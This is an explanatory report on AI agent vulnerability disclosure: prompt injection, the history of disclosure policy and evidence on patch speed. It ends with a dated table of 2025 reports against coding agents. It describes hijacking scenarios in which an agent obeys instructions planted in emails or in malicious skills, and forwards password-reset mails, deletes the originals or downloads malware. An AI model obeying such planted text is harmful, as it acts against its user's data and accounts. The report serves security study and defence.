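# Does publishing AI agent security flaws quickly speed up defences or mainly harm users?

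## What does it mean to disclose a flaw in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read accounts or send messages for a user. Like other software, agents have flaws that an attacker can use. Disclosing a flaw means telling others about it, and a security researcher who finds one has to choose whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. People in computer security have argued over these choices for decades. Publishing a flaw may push the vendor to repair it and help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it also informs attackers, possibly while most users still run the faulty version.

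Access to tools makes a flaw in an AI agent more dangerous. According to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, an agent system consists of at least one generative model and the "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools, and it may run with little or no human oversight. A bad instruction that would make a chatbot produce bad text can lead an agent to act with its user's permissions. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the inbox downloads malware.

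This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explained the mechanism in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025). A language model receives the user's request and the email as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. Willison argued that data becomes easy to steal once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to text that strangers can write, and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three by design. Without a way to send data out, the attacker cannot collect it, but an agent with permission to delete files could still delete them.

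### Three kinds of flaw

Official documents call a flaw a "vulnerability". *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, defines the term to include weaknesses in hardware and configuration as well as software. Separating agent flaws into three kinds is useful because different people can fix each kind.

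An ordinary software bug sits in the code around the model. For example, an agent's chat window might display the model's output without first removing active code, so a script that an attacker has smuggled into the output can run in the user's browser. Web developers have long known this flaw as cross-site scripting, and Google researchers warn of it in a paper that Willison reviewed. The vendor fixes it by correcting the code and issuing a new version.

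Sometimes the code works as its developers intended, and the danger comes from an unsafe setting or a malicious add-on. A user may have allowed the agent to run any command without asking for approval. Users of agents such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines, can also install skills, which are add-on packages that teach the agent new tasks. A malicious skill may also copy passwords. The Australian guidance lists corrupted third-party components among the risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A safer default setting, or removing the package from its store, protects new users, but people who already run the unsafe setup need to be told about it.

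Another flaw is the model's tendency to follow instructions planted in the text it reads. Willison imagined an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and delete the originals. Such an attack requires no coding error, and no vendor has a complete fix.

A single attack can draw on all of these. Planted text contains the instruction, a lax setting lets the agent follow it, and a display bug leaks the data. How a researcher describes such an attack can affect whether a vendor accepts the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four refused them. All the policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. The counts are small, but they suggest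 that vendors are more likely to accept a report that one customer's files reached another than a report that the model follows instructions on a web page, even where both describe the same event.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw enters a product when a developer writes faulty code, ships an unsafe default or connects the model to a new tool. A researcher who later discovers it may report it privately to the vendor. The report often includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates, often with code, that an attacker can use the flaw. The vendor prepares a fix and publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and the versions affected. The advisory usually carries a number from CVE, the public numbering system for known software flaws. Attackers can also read the advisory, or compare the repaired version with the old one to see what changed. Meanwhile, users install the fix.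 Patch uptake is the share of users who have installed it at a given time after its release.

Real cases often depart from this order. Attackers may find a flaw before any researcher does, or a second party may find it independently during the private phase (rediscovery). CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports since 1988, allows for this in *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which tracks six events in no fixed order: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the flaw, a working method of attack becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. Older models merged the last two, but CERT/CC separates them and assumes no causal link, because criminals can have a method that isn't public, and a published method can go unused. Assuming such a link would prejudge much of the question of whether publication harms users.

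This distinction matters in practice. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) assembled public records on exploited software flaws of all sorts. In their first run, one data collector had recorded published attack code as actual attacks, and these entries made up 40% of all attack dates. After they corrected the error, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

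A disclosure policy, whether a researcher's or a vendor's, can shift some of the intervals in this life and barely touches others.

| Interval | Can a disclosure policy change it? |
|---|---|
| Introduction to discovery | Slightly: rewards and legal protection attract more researchers |
| Discovery to private report | Yes: vendors can offer a public contact and promise not to sue |
| Private report to fix | Yes: the researcher can set a deadline for publication |
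| Fix to advisory | Yes: vendor and researcher choose the date |
| Advisory to first attack | Partly: withholding the proof of concept gives attackers more work |
| Fix to installation | Partly: a clear advisory gives users a reason to update |

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no public channel for reporting flaws, so a researcher who wants to report one privately may not know whom to contact.

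The intervals are hard to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date the public disclosure of 98% of their 3,758 exploited flaws, but they found a dated fix for only 15.7% and the date of a private report for none, so nobody can calculate from those records how long a vendor took to act on a report. The attack dates are also unreliable. Of 3,756 dates, 2,401 are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. Another 875 come from direct detection, almost all by honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to record attacks.

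### Silence, coordination and full disclosure

No disclosure means that whoever knows of the flaw keeps it private. Vendors may prefer this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never notice a flaw that nobody mentions. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that there is little data on flaws that stay secret, so it is difficult to check whether this hope is justified.

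In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after there is a fix or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a version in which the researcher proposes a timeline and negotiates it with the vendor, sometimes through a third party. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw agree to keep it private. CISA warns that attackers may rediscover the flaw during a long embargo, and that each additional participant makes a leak more likely.

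Full disclosure means publishing a flaw's details without waiting for a fix. Supporters argue that users deserve to know the danger at once so they can protect themselves and demand action from the vendor, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which orders US federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, raises the objection that attackers could exploit the flaw before the agency responsible can address it.

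These options differ mainly in timing, and the amount of detail is a separate choice. A researcher can warn the public early but withhold the proof of concept, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, or publish a complete technical account after a slow, fully coordinated process. "Fast publication" can therefore mean either an early warning to users to switch off a feature or early instructions for an attack, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

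Publishing a flaw also differs from reporting an incident, in which somebody used a flaw or harm occurred. An advisory describes what could happen to a given version, whereas an incident report describes what did happen and can help victims change their passwords without revealing the method. Sometimes the public first learns of a flaw from news of a breach. Even so, counts of flaws and counts of incidents are poor substitutes for each other. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that the policies dealt mostly with technical weaknesses, while most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content.

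### Who installs the fix

Vendors run hosted agents on their own servers and can repair them for everyone at once, but users who run self-hosted agents must update them themselves. CERT/CC makes the same distinction for software in general. A vendor that also operates the product can deploy a finished fix whether or not the public knows about it, whereas users of installed software must first learn that the fix exists. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), fixes can therefore reach most customers of online services quickly, but reach users of installed software after a delay.

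Publishing a flaw in a hosted agent after it has been fixed exposes hardly anyone. Any benefit comes from the pressure to fix the flaw before the publication date and from what other developers learn. If the flaw is published before the fix, users can do little except disconnect the agent. With a self-hosted agent, even a well-run coordinated disclosure starts a race between users installing the update and attackers exploiting the flaw, because attackers can use the advisory to find it. Leaving the fix out of the release notes does not avoid the problem. CISA advises vendors against such silent fixes because far fewer users install them.

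Many agents run partly on the user's machine and partly on the vendor's servers. A coding agent, for example, can run on a programmer's laptop while its model runs on the vendor's servers, so the user must install an update to fix some flaws but not others. Users also combine tools themselves, and Willison observed that no single vendor can protect them when they do. CERT/CC faced a similar problem when it published a notice about a weakness common to all image and text classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method. The method's inventors could not repair products that other people had built with it, and no list of those products existed. Prompt injection is likewise not specific to one vendor, so it is unclear who should receive the private report.

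### The two claims in testable form

"Publication speeds up defences" can mean three measurable things. Vendors may fix flaws sooner after receiving a private report. Users may install patches sooner, so that, for example, more of them have updated thirty days after release. Fewer flaws of the same kind may appear later, in that product or in other companies' agents. This third effect depends on developers searching for other flaws of the same class, as CISA urges. The claim fails if vendors would have fixed flaws as quickly in private, users ignore the advisories and developers keep making the same mistakes.

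Publishing a flaw before it is fixed harms users to the extent that they lose more than they would have if the researcher had waited for the fix. If a hundred people lose money after an early publication, and thirty of them would have lost it anyway to attackers who had found the flaw on their own, the publication caused seventy of the losses. Early publication can also reduce losses, if the warning leads enough users to disconnect a vulnerable agent in time.

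Nobody observes L₀, and it is seldom safe to assume it is zero. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the early victims. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But an attack on a machine that already has the fix causes no loss, so the rise in attacks does not by itself show how many users publication harmed.

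Publishing a flaw quickly can harm current users and also speed up defences that protect later ones. Few measures exist for comparing these harms and benefits, even for conventional software. Householder and Spring (2022), in *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)*, noted that coordinated disclosure had become the consensus response to faulty software, although researchers had proposed few indicators of whether it works.

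## How did other software ecosystems decide when to publish flaws?

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the vendor. DARPA, the US defence research agency, formed the team that became CERT/CC in November 1988, after a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) hit the early internet. The team collected reports of flaws, passed them to vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) explained in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this worked badly because vendors had no reason to hurry when CERT/CC would not publish before there was a fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who planned to go public.

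In *FIRST and CERT*, Spafford (1994) defended CERT but acknowledged the delays. Its main job was to help organisations after break-ins, and it usually had too few staff to do much else. It gave researchers one trusted route to vendors, but some vendors replied slowly or not at all. Neither Schneier nor Spafford counted the late fixes, so the evidence that vendors were slow in those years comes mostly from the accounts of people who dealt with them.

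### Bugtraq and full disclosure

Scott Chasin launched Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, on 5 November 1993. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, anyone could post without waiting for an intermediary to check the report and perhaps remove details. The list soon brought together hackers, academics, system administrators and vendors' staff. Chasin's *Message from the moderator* (1995) told subscribers that the list was for detailed discussion of holes in the Unix operating system, including how to exploit and fix them. Aleph One's *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996) also invited attack code, temporary workarounds and subscribers' experiences with vendors, so a slow vendor risked bad publicity as well as attacks.

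*The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999), written by a founder of the company that maintained Bugtraq, argues for full disclosure. The honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and attack code sometimes appears between the private report and the fix. Administrators who know the details can check their own networks and apply a workaround until the fix arrives. Programmers also learn from published mistakes, such as the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into memory than the allotted space can hold. Rauch wrote that new attacks of this kind had once appeared ten times a week but had slowed to a trickle.

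Rauch gave no data for the decline, and later events make it doubtful. Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in 2001, exploited a buffer overrun. *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, by Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, compiled public records of 27,000 flaws disclosed between 1996 and 2008 and found that discoveries by outsiders had not declined over a decade. Programmers may still have learned something, since they were also writing far more software.

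Rauch conceded that published attack code could cause major damage, but asked what would have happened without publication. He pointed to a then-recent flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines open to attack. Attackers hit relatively few of them, and patches followed quickly. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, and Rauch said that nobody could easily tell which flaws attackers were using. He also noted that Bugtraq encouraged people to notify vendors before posting, so in practice many supporters of full disclosure gave vendors a chance to act first.

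Microsoft became the main target of hackers who publicized flaws. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Goerzen and Coleman report that most security specialists thought the tool exposed a flaw, but Microsoft denied that there was one. Other hackers followed with more tools and public ridicule, and in 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman partly credit the campaign, but their account draws on interviews with the hackers involved, and the destructive worms of 2001 had given Microsoft another reason to change.

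The pressure also made private reporting more attractive. Weld Pond, a member of the hacker group L0pht, wrote in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that Microsoft and Lotus had recently fixed the flaws he reported within two weeks. He argued that it made sense to tell vendors first when they were that responsive.

### CERT/CC sets a deadline

On 3 October 2000, the head of CERT/CC's flaw-handling team announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC would publish reported flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*).

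CERT/CC (2000) defended its 45-day deadline against critics on both sides. It argued that large organisations would already find 45 days difficult, so a shorter deadline would not produce faster fixes, and that announcing a flaw nobody was exploiting might endanger the public for no gain. But if CERT/CC stayed silent until a fix arrived, it expected frustrated researchers to publish on their own to pressure the vendor, often with working attack code. The deadline therefore gave researchers a reason to report privately and vendors a reason to act.

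CERT/CC would still not distribute attack code, because in its experience such code helped far fewer people than attackers harmed with it. It would publish a flaw sooner if attackers were already using it, and later if the fix required changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported that people in the field still disagreed sharply about disclosure. Marcus Ranum, who had founded a security software company, had complained that July that full disclosure was creating "armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, replied to such complaints that some vendors would not repair a flaw until they saw proof that an attack worked. Days before CERT/CC's new rule took effect, the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski published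 an Internet Explorer flaw after giving Microsoft 24 hours' notice. The rule's deadline applied only to CERT/CC's own publications, so others could still publish sooner.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period. CERT/CC now aims to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, with some room for negotiation.

### The worms of 2001

The dispute over publishing flaws intensified after a year of costly worms. Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, named five of them in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001): Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a flaw with published step-by-step instructions, and some contained the same code and even the same file names as those instructions.

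Culp also disputed the benefits of publishing such instructions. He argued that administrators need to know how to install a patch, but not how the attack works. He also said publication had not persuaded users to protect themselves. Patches had been available before each of these worms, in some cases for a year, but few people had installed them. He wanted researchers to work privately with the vendor and then publish only which products were affected, what damage was possible and how users could protect themselves.

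The copied code is good evidence that published details helped the worms' creators, though it can't show that they would have failed without those details. But Code Red does little to support a longer embargo. The security company eEye told Microsoft about the flaw in May 2001 and waited to publish until Microsoft released the patch on 18 June, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. Critics still accused eEye of giving too many details. Everyone suddenly needed the June patch in August, according to MSDN Magazine's *Lessons Learned from Sircam and Code Red* (2001). Users had already had weeks to install it, and most of the damage came from delays in doing so.

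Schneier answered Culp with what he called the window of exposure, which can be drawn as a graph of the danger to users over time. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again when the news spreads, and jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool. It falls after a patch appears, but never to zero, because some users do not install it. The aim is to minimise the total area under the curve. Secrecy may keep the danger low but let it last for years, whereas publication increases it at first but may bring it down sooner.

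Schneier thought that publication had made the area smaller, though he offered no measurements. He also defended publishing demonstration code, because vendors, including Microsoft, had dismissed reports as theoretical until someone produced it, and because it let others test whether a patch worked. But he thought researchers should give vendors a few weeks' notice, should not distribute easy-to-use attack tools, and should not publish flaws in systems that are hard to fix and whose failure would cause serious harm, such as air traffic control.

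### Coordinated disclosure becomes the norm

By then both camps favoured telling the vendor first, but coordinating several vendors proved difficult. In October 2001 researchers at Oulu University in Finland found flaws related to SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and delayed publishing them because so many products shared them. The following March, Schneier reported in *Crypto-Gram* that CERT/CC attributed the long delay to the number of vendors. Two companies then independently found a flaw in the Apache web server. One was coordinating its announcement with Apache's developers and CERT/CC when the other published, and eWeek quoted the first company's co-founder complaining that many users now had no patch.

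Frei and colleagues described coordinated disclosure, which they called "responsible disclosure", as the accepted middle course, in which the vendor owes the researcher a prompt fix and credit for the discovery. The researcher's main leverage is still the threat of full disclosure if the vendor stops responding. Two companies had also begun to buy flaws from researchers and pass them to the vendors. Their purchases made up about 10% of the published flaws in the affected vendors' products from late 2004, and more than 15% in 2007. In 2014 the international standards body ISO published a formal standard for the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147.

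Bugtraq went quiet in 2021. Bugtraq (2026) announced its return in August 2026 as a free, public list.

### The Month of Browser Bugs

H.D. Moore, the creator of the attack-testing toolkit Metasploit, published a browser flaw every day in July 2006. He had found the flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed altered data to software to see whether it fails. According to The Register (2006), he had first warned software makers that attackers could use the same tools, and went public because their response seemed slow. *A Month of Browser Bugs* (Schneier, 2006) lists 25 flaws in Internet Explorer, two each in Mozilla and Safari, and one each in Opera and Konqueror. Moore chose demonstrations that did not directly let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine.

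Microsoft had seen the flaws in advance. Its spokesman said in CIO's *After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs* that some could crash the browser and that earlier updates had already fixed others. But Sachs wrote in *Browser Bug of the Month Club*, a warning from the SANS Internet Storm Center, that the first two appeared to be unpatched.

Moore's precaution failed for at least one flaw. On 18 July he published a seemingly harmless demonstration of a crash in WebViewFolderIcon, a Windows component that web pages could call through Internet Explorer. It showed attackers where to look. In late September others published code that used the flaw to take over a machine, and criminals soon placed such code on websites. Microsoft did not release a patch until 10 October, twelve weeks after Moore's post.

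Browser makers also took up fuzzing, Moore's method. Mozilla released its own fuzzer for JavaScript, the language of web pages, in 2007. Fuzzing was already spreading, so Moore's campaign may have had little to do with their decision. Security researcher Johann Rehberger revived the monthly format for AI agents in August 2025.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its own. The team gave vendors 90 days and then published the technical details, whether or not the vendor had released a fix. This deadline was twice as long as CERT/CC's but much less negotiable. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled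 a fix.

Later revisions focused more on giving users time to install fixes. Until 2020, the team usually published soon after the vendor released a fix, so a fast vendor's customers had little time to install it. In 2020, it began to wait the full 90 days by default, even if the fix came early. From 2021, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor missed the deadline and had no agreed extension, the team published immediately. Vendors had seven days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. These periods remained in force through 2024.

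When Google's Project Zero began, some vendors took more than six months to fix the flaws it reported. By January 2020, it reported that vendors were fixing 97.7% of its findings within its disclosure deadline. The deadline is a plausible cause, but vendors had also improved their security teams in those years, and few could ignore a report from Google. An unknown researcher who set the same deadline might get a slower response.

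### How fixes reach users

Once a fix exists, the risk of publishing a flaw depends on how soon users receive the fix. Frei and colleagues attributed the delays they found in browser updates mostly to how automated the updating was. Software ecosystems have adopted different publication customs to suit how they distribute software.

| Ecosystem | How a fix reaches users | Usual practice on publication |
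|---|---|---|
| Browsers | The browser downloads it automatically | The vendor withholds details until most users have updated |
| Linux distributions | Each distributor packages it and administrators install it | Distributors share the report privately for at most 14 days |
| Linux kernel | Developers add it to public code, which distributors then adopt | Developers fix the flaw without a special announcement |
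| Package registries | The registry offers a new version and developers update their projects | The registry or the package's author publishes an advisory |
| Medical and industrial devices | The manufacturer tests it and the operator schedules the installation | The advisory includes other protective steps, sometimes before a fix |

Automatic updates helped browser users most. Administrators facing the Code Red worm had to download the patch themselves, but Google's Chrome, released in 2008, updated itself in the background. If most users have the fix within days, a vendor can publish full details of the flaw a few weeks later at little risk.

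Linux distributors bundle the same free software into competing operating systems, so as soon as one of them releases a fix, attackers can read it and target the customers of the others. The distributors use a shared private mailing list to prepare their fixes together. The embargo can be short because each distributor mainly has to package and test a fix to code they all already have.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have long treated security flaws much like other bugs. Their code is public, so a conspicuous warning would point attackers to the fix before distributors had delivered it. Without a warning, inattentive attackers may miss the fix, but skilled ones can still study the change, and administrators may not realise that it is urgent. This is the danger CISA sees in silent fixes. Since 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned CVE numbers to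 their fixes themselves, but they assign so many that administrators struggle to pick out the serious ones.

A package registry is a public store of ready-made components that programmers include in their own software. An ordinary flaw in a component can remain in thousands of products until each developer installs the fixed version. A malicious package is a simpler case because an immediate warning lets victims remove it and gives its creator no new information.

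Devices are the least favourable case for early publication. Frei and colleagues observed that users cannot patch many of the embedded computers society depends on, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine to update it. Early publication is tolerable there only if operators can reduce the danger another way, such as disconnecting the device from the network. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* also lists an EU rule that requires manufacturers to adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027.

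### Which conditions do AI agents share?

Hosted agents are in an even better position than browsers, because users have nothing to install. But if several companies' agents share a flaw, the first company to publish exposes the others' customers, as with SNMP and the Linux distributions.

AI companies have no routine like the distributors' shared list. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. Recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a researcher who found a flaw common to many systems had to notify each company separately. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know about the existing channels, whereas researchers in 1993 knew they could send a report to CERT/CC.

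Self-hosted agents that update themselves resemble browsers, and waiting a short time after the fix to publish the flaw's details would protect most of their users. Users who must update by hand are more like the web-server administrators of 2001. Delaying the advisory helps less when the agent's source code is public, because attackers can study the fix, as they can with the Linux kernel. A malicious skill is like a malicious package, so there is little reason to delay a warning.

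The usual deadlines assume that a vendor can finish a fix, so they do not fit prompt injection. Prompt injection is closer to Schneier's exception for systems that nobody can easily repair. Even so, many users of agents can accept the loss of convenience and disconnect the agent from their email or withdraw its permission to send messages, whereas air traffic controllers have no such option.

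## Does publication make vendors fix flaws faster?

Rauch and Schneier both believed that vendors hurry once the public knows about a flaw, but neither had measurements. Testing this requires knowing, for many flaws, when the vendor learned of the flaw, when the public learned of it, and when the vendor released a patch. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang collected these dates for the early 2000s. They presented their results at a conference in 2006 and published a journal version in 2010.

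In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) defined disclosure as publishing information about a flaw before the vendor has issued a patch. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which complement each other because CERT/CC normally kept a report private for up to 45 days, while anyone could post to SecurityFocus's Bugtraq list without warning the vendor.

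Simply comparing the average repair times of published and private flaws would be misleading. Some flaws still had no patch when the records ended, and leaving them out would make vendors look faster than they were. Others began as private reports and became public before the patch arrived, so they belong partly to each group. Researchers handle both problems with a hazard model, a method that medical statisticians use to study survival. It estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not done so already. In its standard form,

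h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βD(t) + γX)

where h₀(t) is the baseline chance on day t, D(t) is 0 while the flaw is private and 1 once it is public, and X stands for other characteristics, such as the flaw's severity. A flaw that becomes public on day 30 counts as private for the first 30 days and as public from then on. A flaw without a patch still shows that the vendor took at least as long as the records cover. The number of interest is exp(β), the factor by which publication multiplies the daily chance of a patch.

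Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely (2.37 times as likely) to release a patch on any given day. This measures how quickly vendors patched, not how many eventually did. They also estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The two figures are compatible. If a vendor had a constant 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day while a flaw was private, the average wait would be 50 days. Publication would raise the daily chance to about 4.7% and cut the average wait by 29 days, to 21.

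The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports almost the same main result. Its abstract gives the rise in the daily chance of a patch as "nearly two and a half times", which matches the earlier factor of 2.37, but no longer includes a saving in days. The researchers also found consistent results in a second public data set.

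Other factors besides publicity also affected how quickly vendors responded. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors were slower to respond to flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC. The researchers suggested this might be because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and supplied a useful analysis of the flaw. A vendor may therefore act sooner on a private report from someone it knows than on a stranger's public post.

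Vendors that received private reports from CERT/CC knew about the publication deadline and already expected publicity. For those flaws, the estimate measures only the effect of publication beyond that of the threat to publish. Vendors who expect permanent secrecy may be even slower to fix flaws, as the complaints about the 1990s suggest.

Researchers also chose which flaws to publish, and their choices could distort the estimate in either direction. If a researcher publishes because the vendor says a patch is nearly ready, publication will seem to have produced the patch. An outbreak of attacks can prompt both early publication and a hurried repair. Researchers who publish because a vendor is slow to act make publication look ineffective. Statistical controls for severity or type of vendor do not remove these problems. Looking only at flaws published on the first day avoids some of them,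 because nobody has yet seen how the vendor responds, but people may be more willing to publish some kinds of flaw immediately than others.

### Derek Jones's reanalysis

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, got what looked like the opposite result from the data that Arora and colleagues had released. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), he plotted the share of flaws still unpatched over time and found that published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones.

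Jones suspected a selection effect, in which people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those flaws first. This could hide a real benefit of publication. As a hypothetical example, suppose vendors take 20 days to fix a severe flaw and 60 days to fix a minor one, and that publication cuts each time by a quarter, to 15 and 45 days. If 80% of privately reported flaws but only 20% of published flaws are severe, privately reported flaws take 28 days to fix on average and published flaws take 39, even though publication speeds up both kinds of repair.

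To test this explanation, Jones fitted a hazard model that accounted for severity, year and type of vendor. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average, with a larger gap for minor flaws than for severe ones. An improved model raised the figure to 63%. He therefore read the raw curve as misleading and the data as supporting Arora and colleagues.

However, Jones's printed output seems to show the opposite. In a hazard model of patching, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch and so a shorter wait. His coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are positive, which matches the finding that both get patches sooner. His averaged coefficient for private reporting is also positive, so unless he labelled the variable the wrong way round, his first model associates private reports with faster patches, as the raw curve does.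 For a flaw of average severity, though, the association changes by year, with faster patches linked to private reporting in 2001 and 2002 but to publication in 2003.

Neither reading deserves much weight. Jones called the quality of the model "very poor" because it explained only about 15% of the variation (23% after the update), and he calculated no margin of error for his average. He also said the data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas Arora and colleagues listed CERT/CC and SecurityFocus as their main sources, so he may not have analysed exactly the same records. The journal article remains the stronger evidence that publication sped up patches, but The Shape of Code shows how much the answer can depend on how an analyst separates the effect of publication from the kinds of flaw that people publish.

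### Does early attack code create urgency?

After a vendor releases a patch, the companies that use the product must install it, and publicity may affect them differently from the vendor. Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that attack code was public before the patch for about a third of them. This gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to deal with these flaws, even after the patch came out. The researchers concluded that early attack code did not create a sense of urgency.

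This result is compatible with that of Arora and colleagues, who measured how soon vendors released patches after any kind of disclosure. Kenna and Cyentia largely measured how soon companies installed patches after someone published an exploit. Publication could lead vendors to release patches sooner without leading customers to install them sooner. After the worms of 2001, Culp had similarly complained that publication didn't get administrators to install patches.

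Selection could also explain why the companies were slow. Help Net Security notes that researchers sometimes publish because a vendor has declined to make a patch or warn its users. Such vendors' products may also be harder to update, so the same neglect could explain both the early attack code and the slow installation. All 473 flaws in the sample had been used in attacks, so it excludes any case in which early publication led a vendor and its customers to close a flaw before attackers used it.

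The link between published code and attacks is also uncertain because antivirus companies can use published attack code to write the signatures their products use to recognise attacks. Publication might therefore make attacks easier to detect without making them more common. The 47-day head start was also not equally dangerous for everyone, since only 6% of the exploits showed up at more than one in a hundred organisations. Still, 47 days is a long time for attackers to have working code while users have no patch, and the study contains no evidence that defenders later made up the time.

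Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied, and defenders were faster in the rest. More than 80% of the exploited flaws had a patch by the time their CVE entry appeared. For those flaws, a faster vendor would have helped only if users had also installed the patch sooner.

Users of self-hosted AI agents may be as slow as the companies in this study, unless the agent updates itself.

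### The Month of AI Bugs

For AI agents, the evidence consists mostly of dated individual cases. Many come from Rehberger, who privately reported flaws to AI agent vendors during part of 2025, then published his findings in August. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the announcement on his blog, promised more than 20 posts, mostly about coding agents. The final list, Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, has 29. Rehberger wanted to teach developers and users about attacks on agents, but he also hoped to put pressure on vendors. The project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), says it aims to draw attention to unresponsive vendors to encourage "timely action".

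Every coding agent he examined had flaws. According to the announcement, many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped answering. Some vendors seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection, yet kept giving their agents riskier abilities.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, *Cursor IDE* (2025), *Amp Code*, *Amazon Q Developer* and *AWS Kiro* (2025) describe flaws that the vendors had fixed before publication. But *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025), *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025) and *Cline* describe flaws for which Embrace The Red knew of no fix. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) lists the first 15 posts by date.

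| Agent and vendor | Private report, 2025 | Fix | Publication, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May | 6 June, after 11 days | 11 August |
| Cursor | 30 June | Ready on 7 July, released by 29 July | 4 August |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | Early July | Before publication | 5 August |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 4 July | 17 July, after 13 days | Second half of August |
| Kiro (AWS) | 15 July | By 5 August, within 21 days | Second half of August |
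| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April | None known after 120 days | 6 August |
| OpenHands (All-Hands AI) | 13 March | None known | 9 August |
| Windsurf | 30 May | None known | Second half of August |
| Cline | 29 May | None known | Second half of August |

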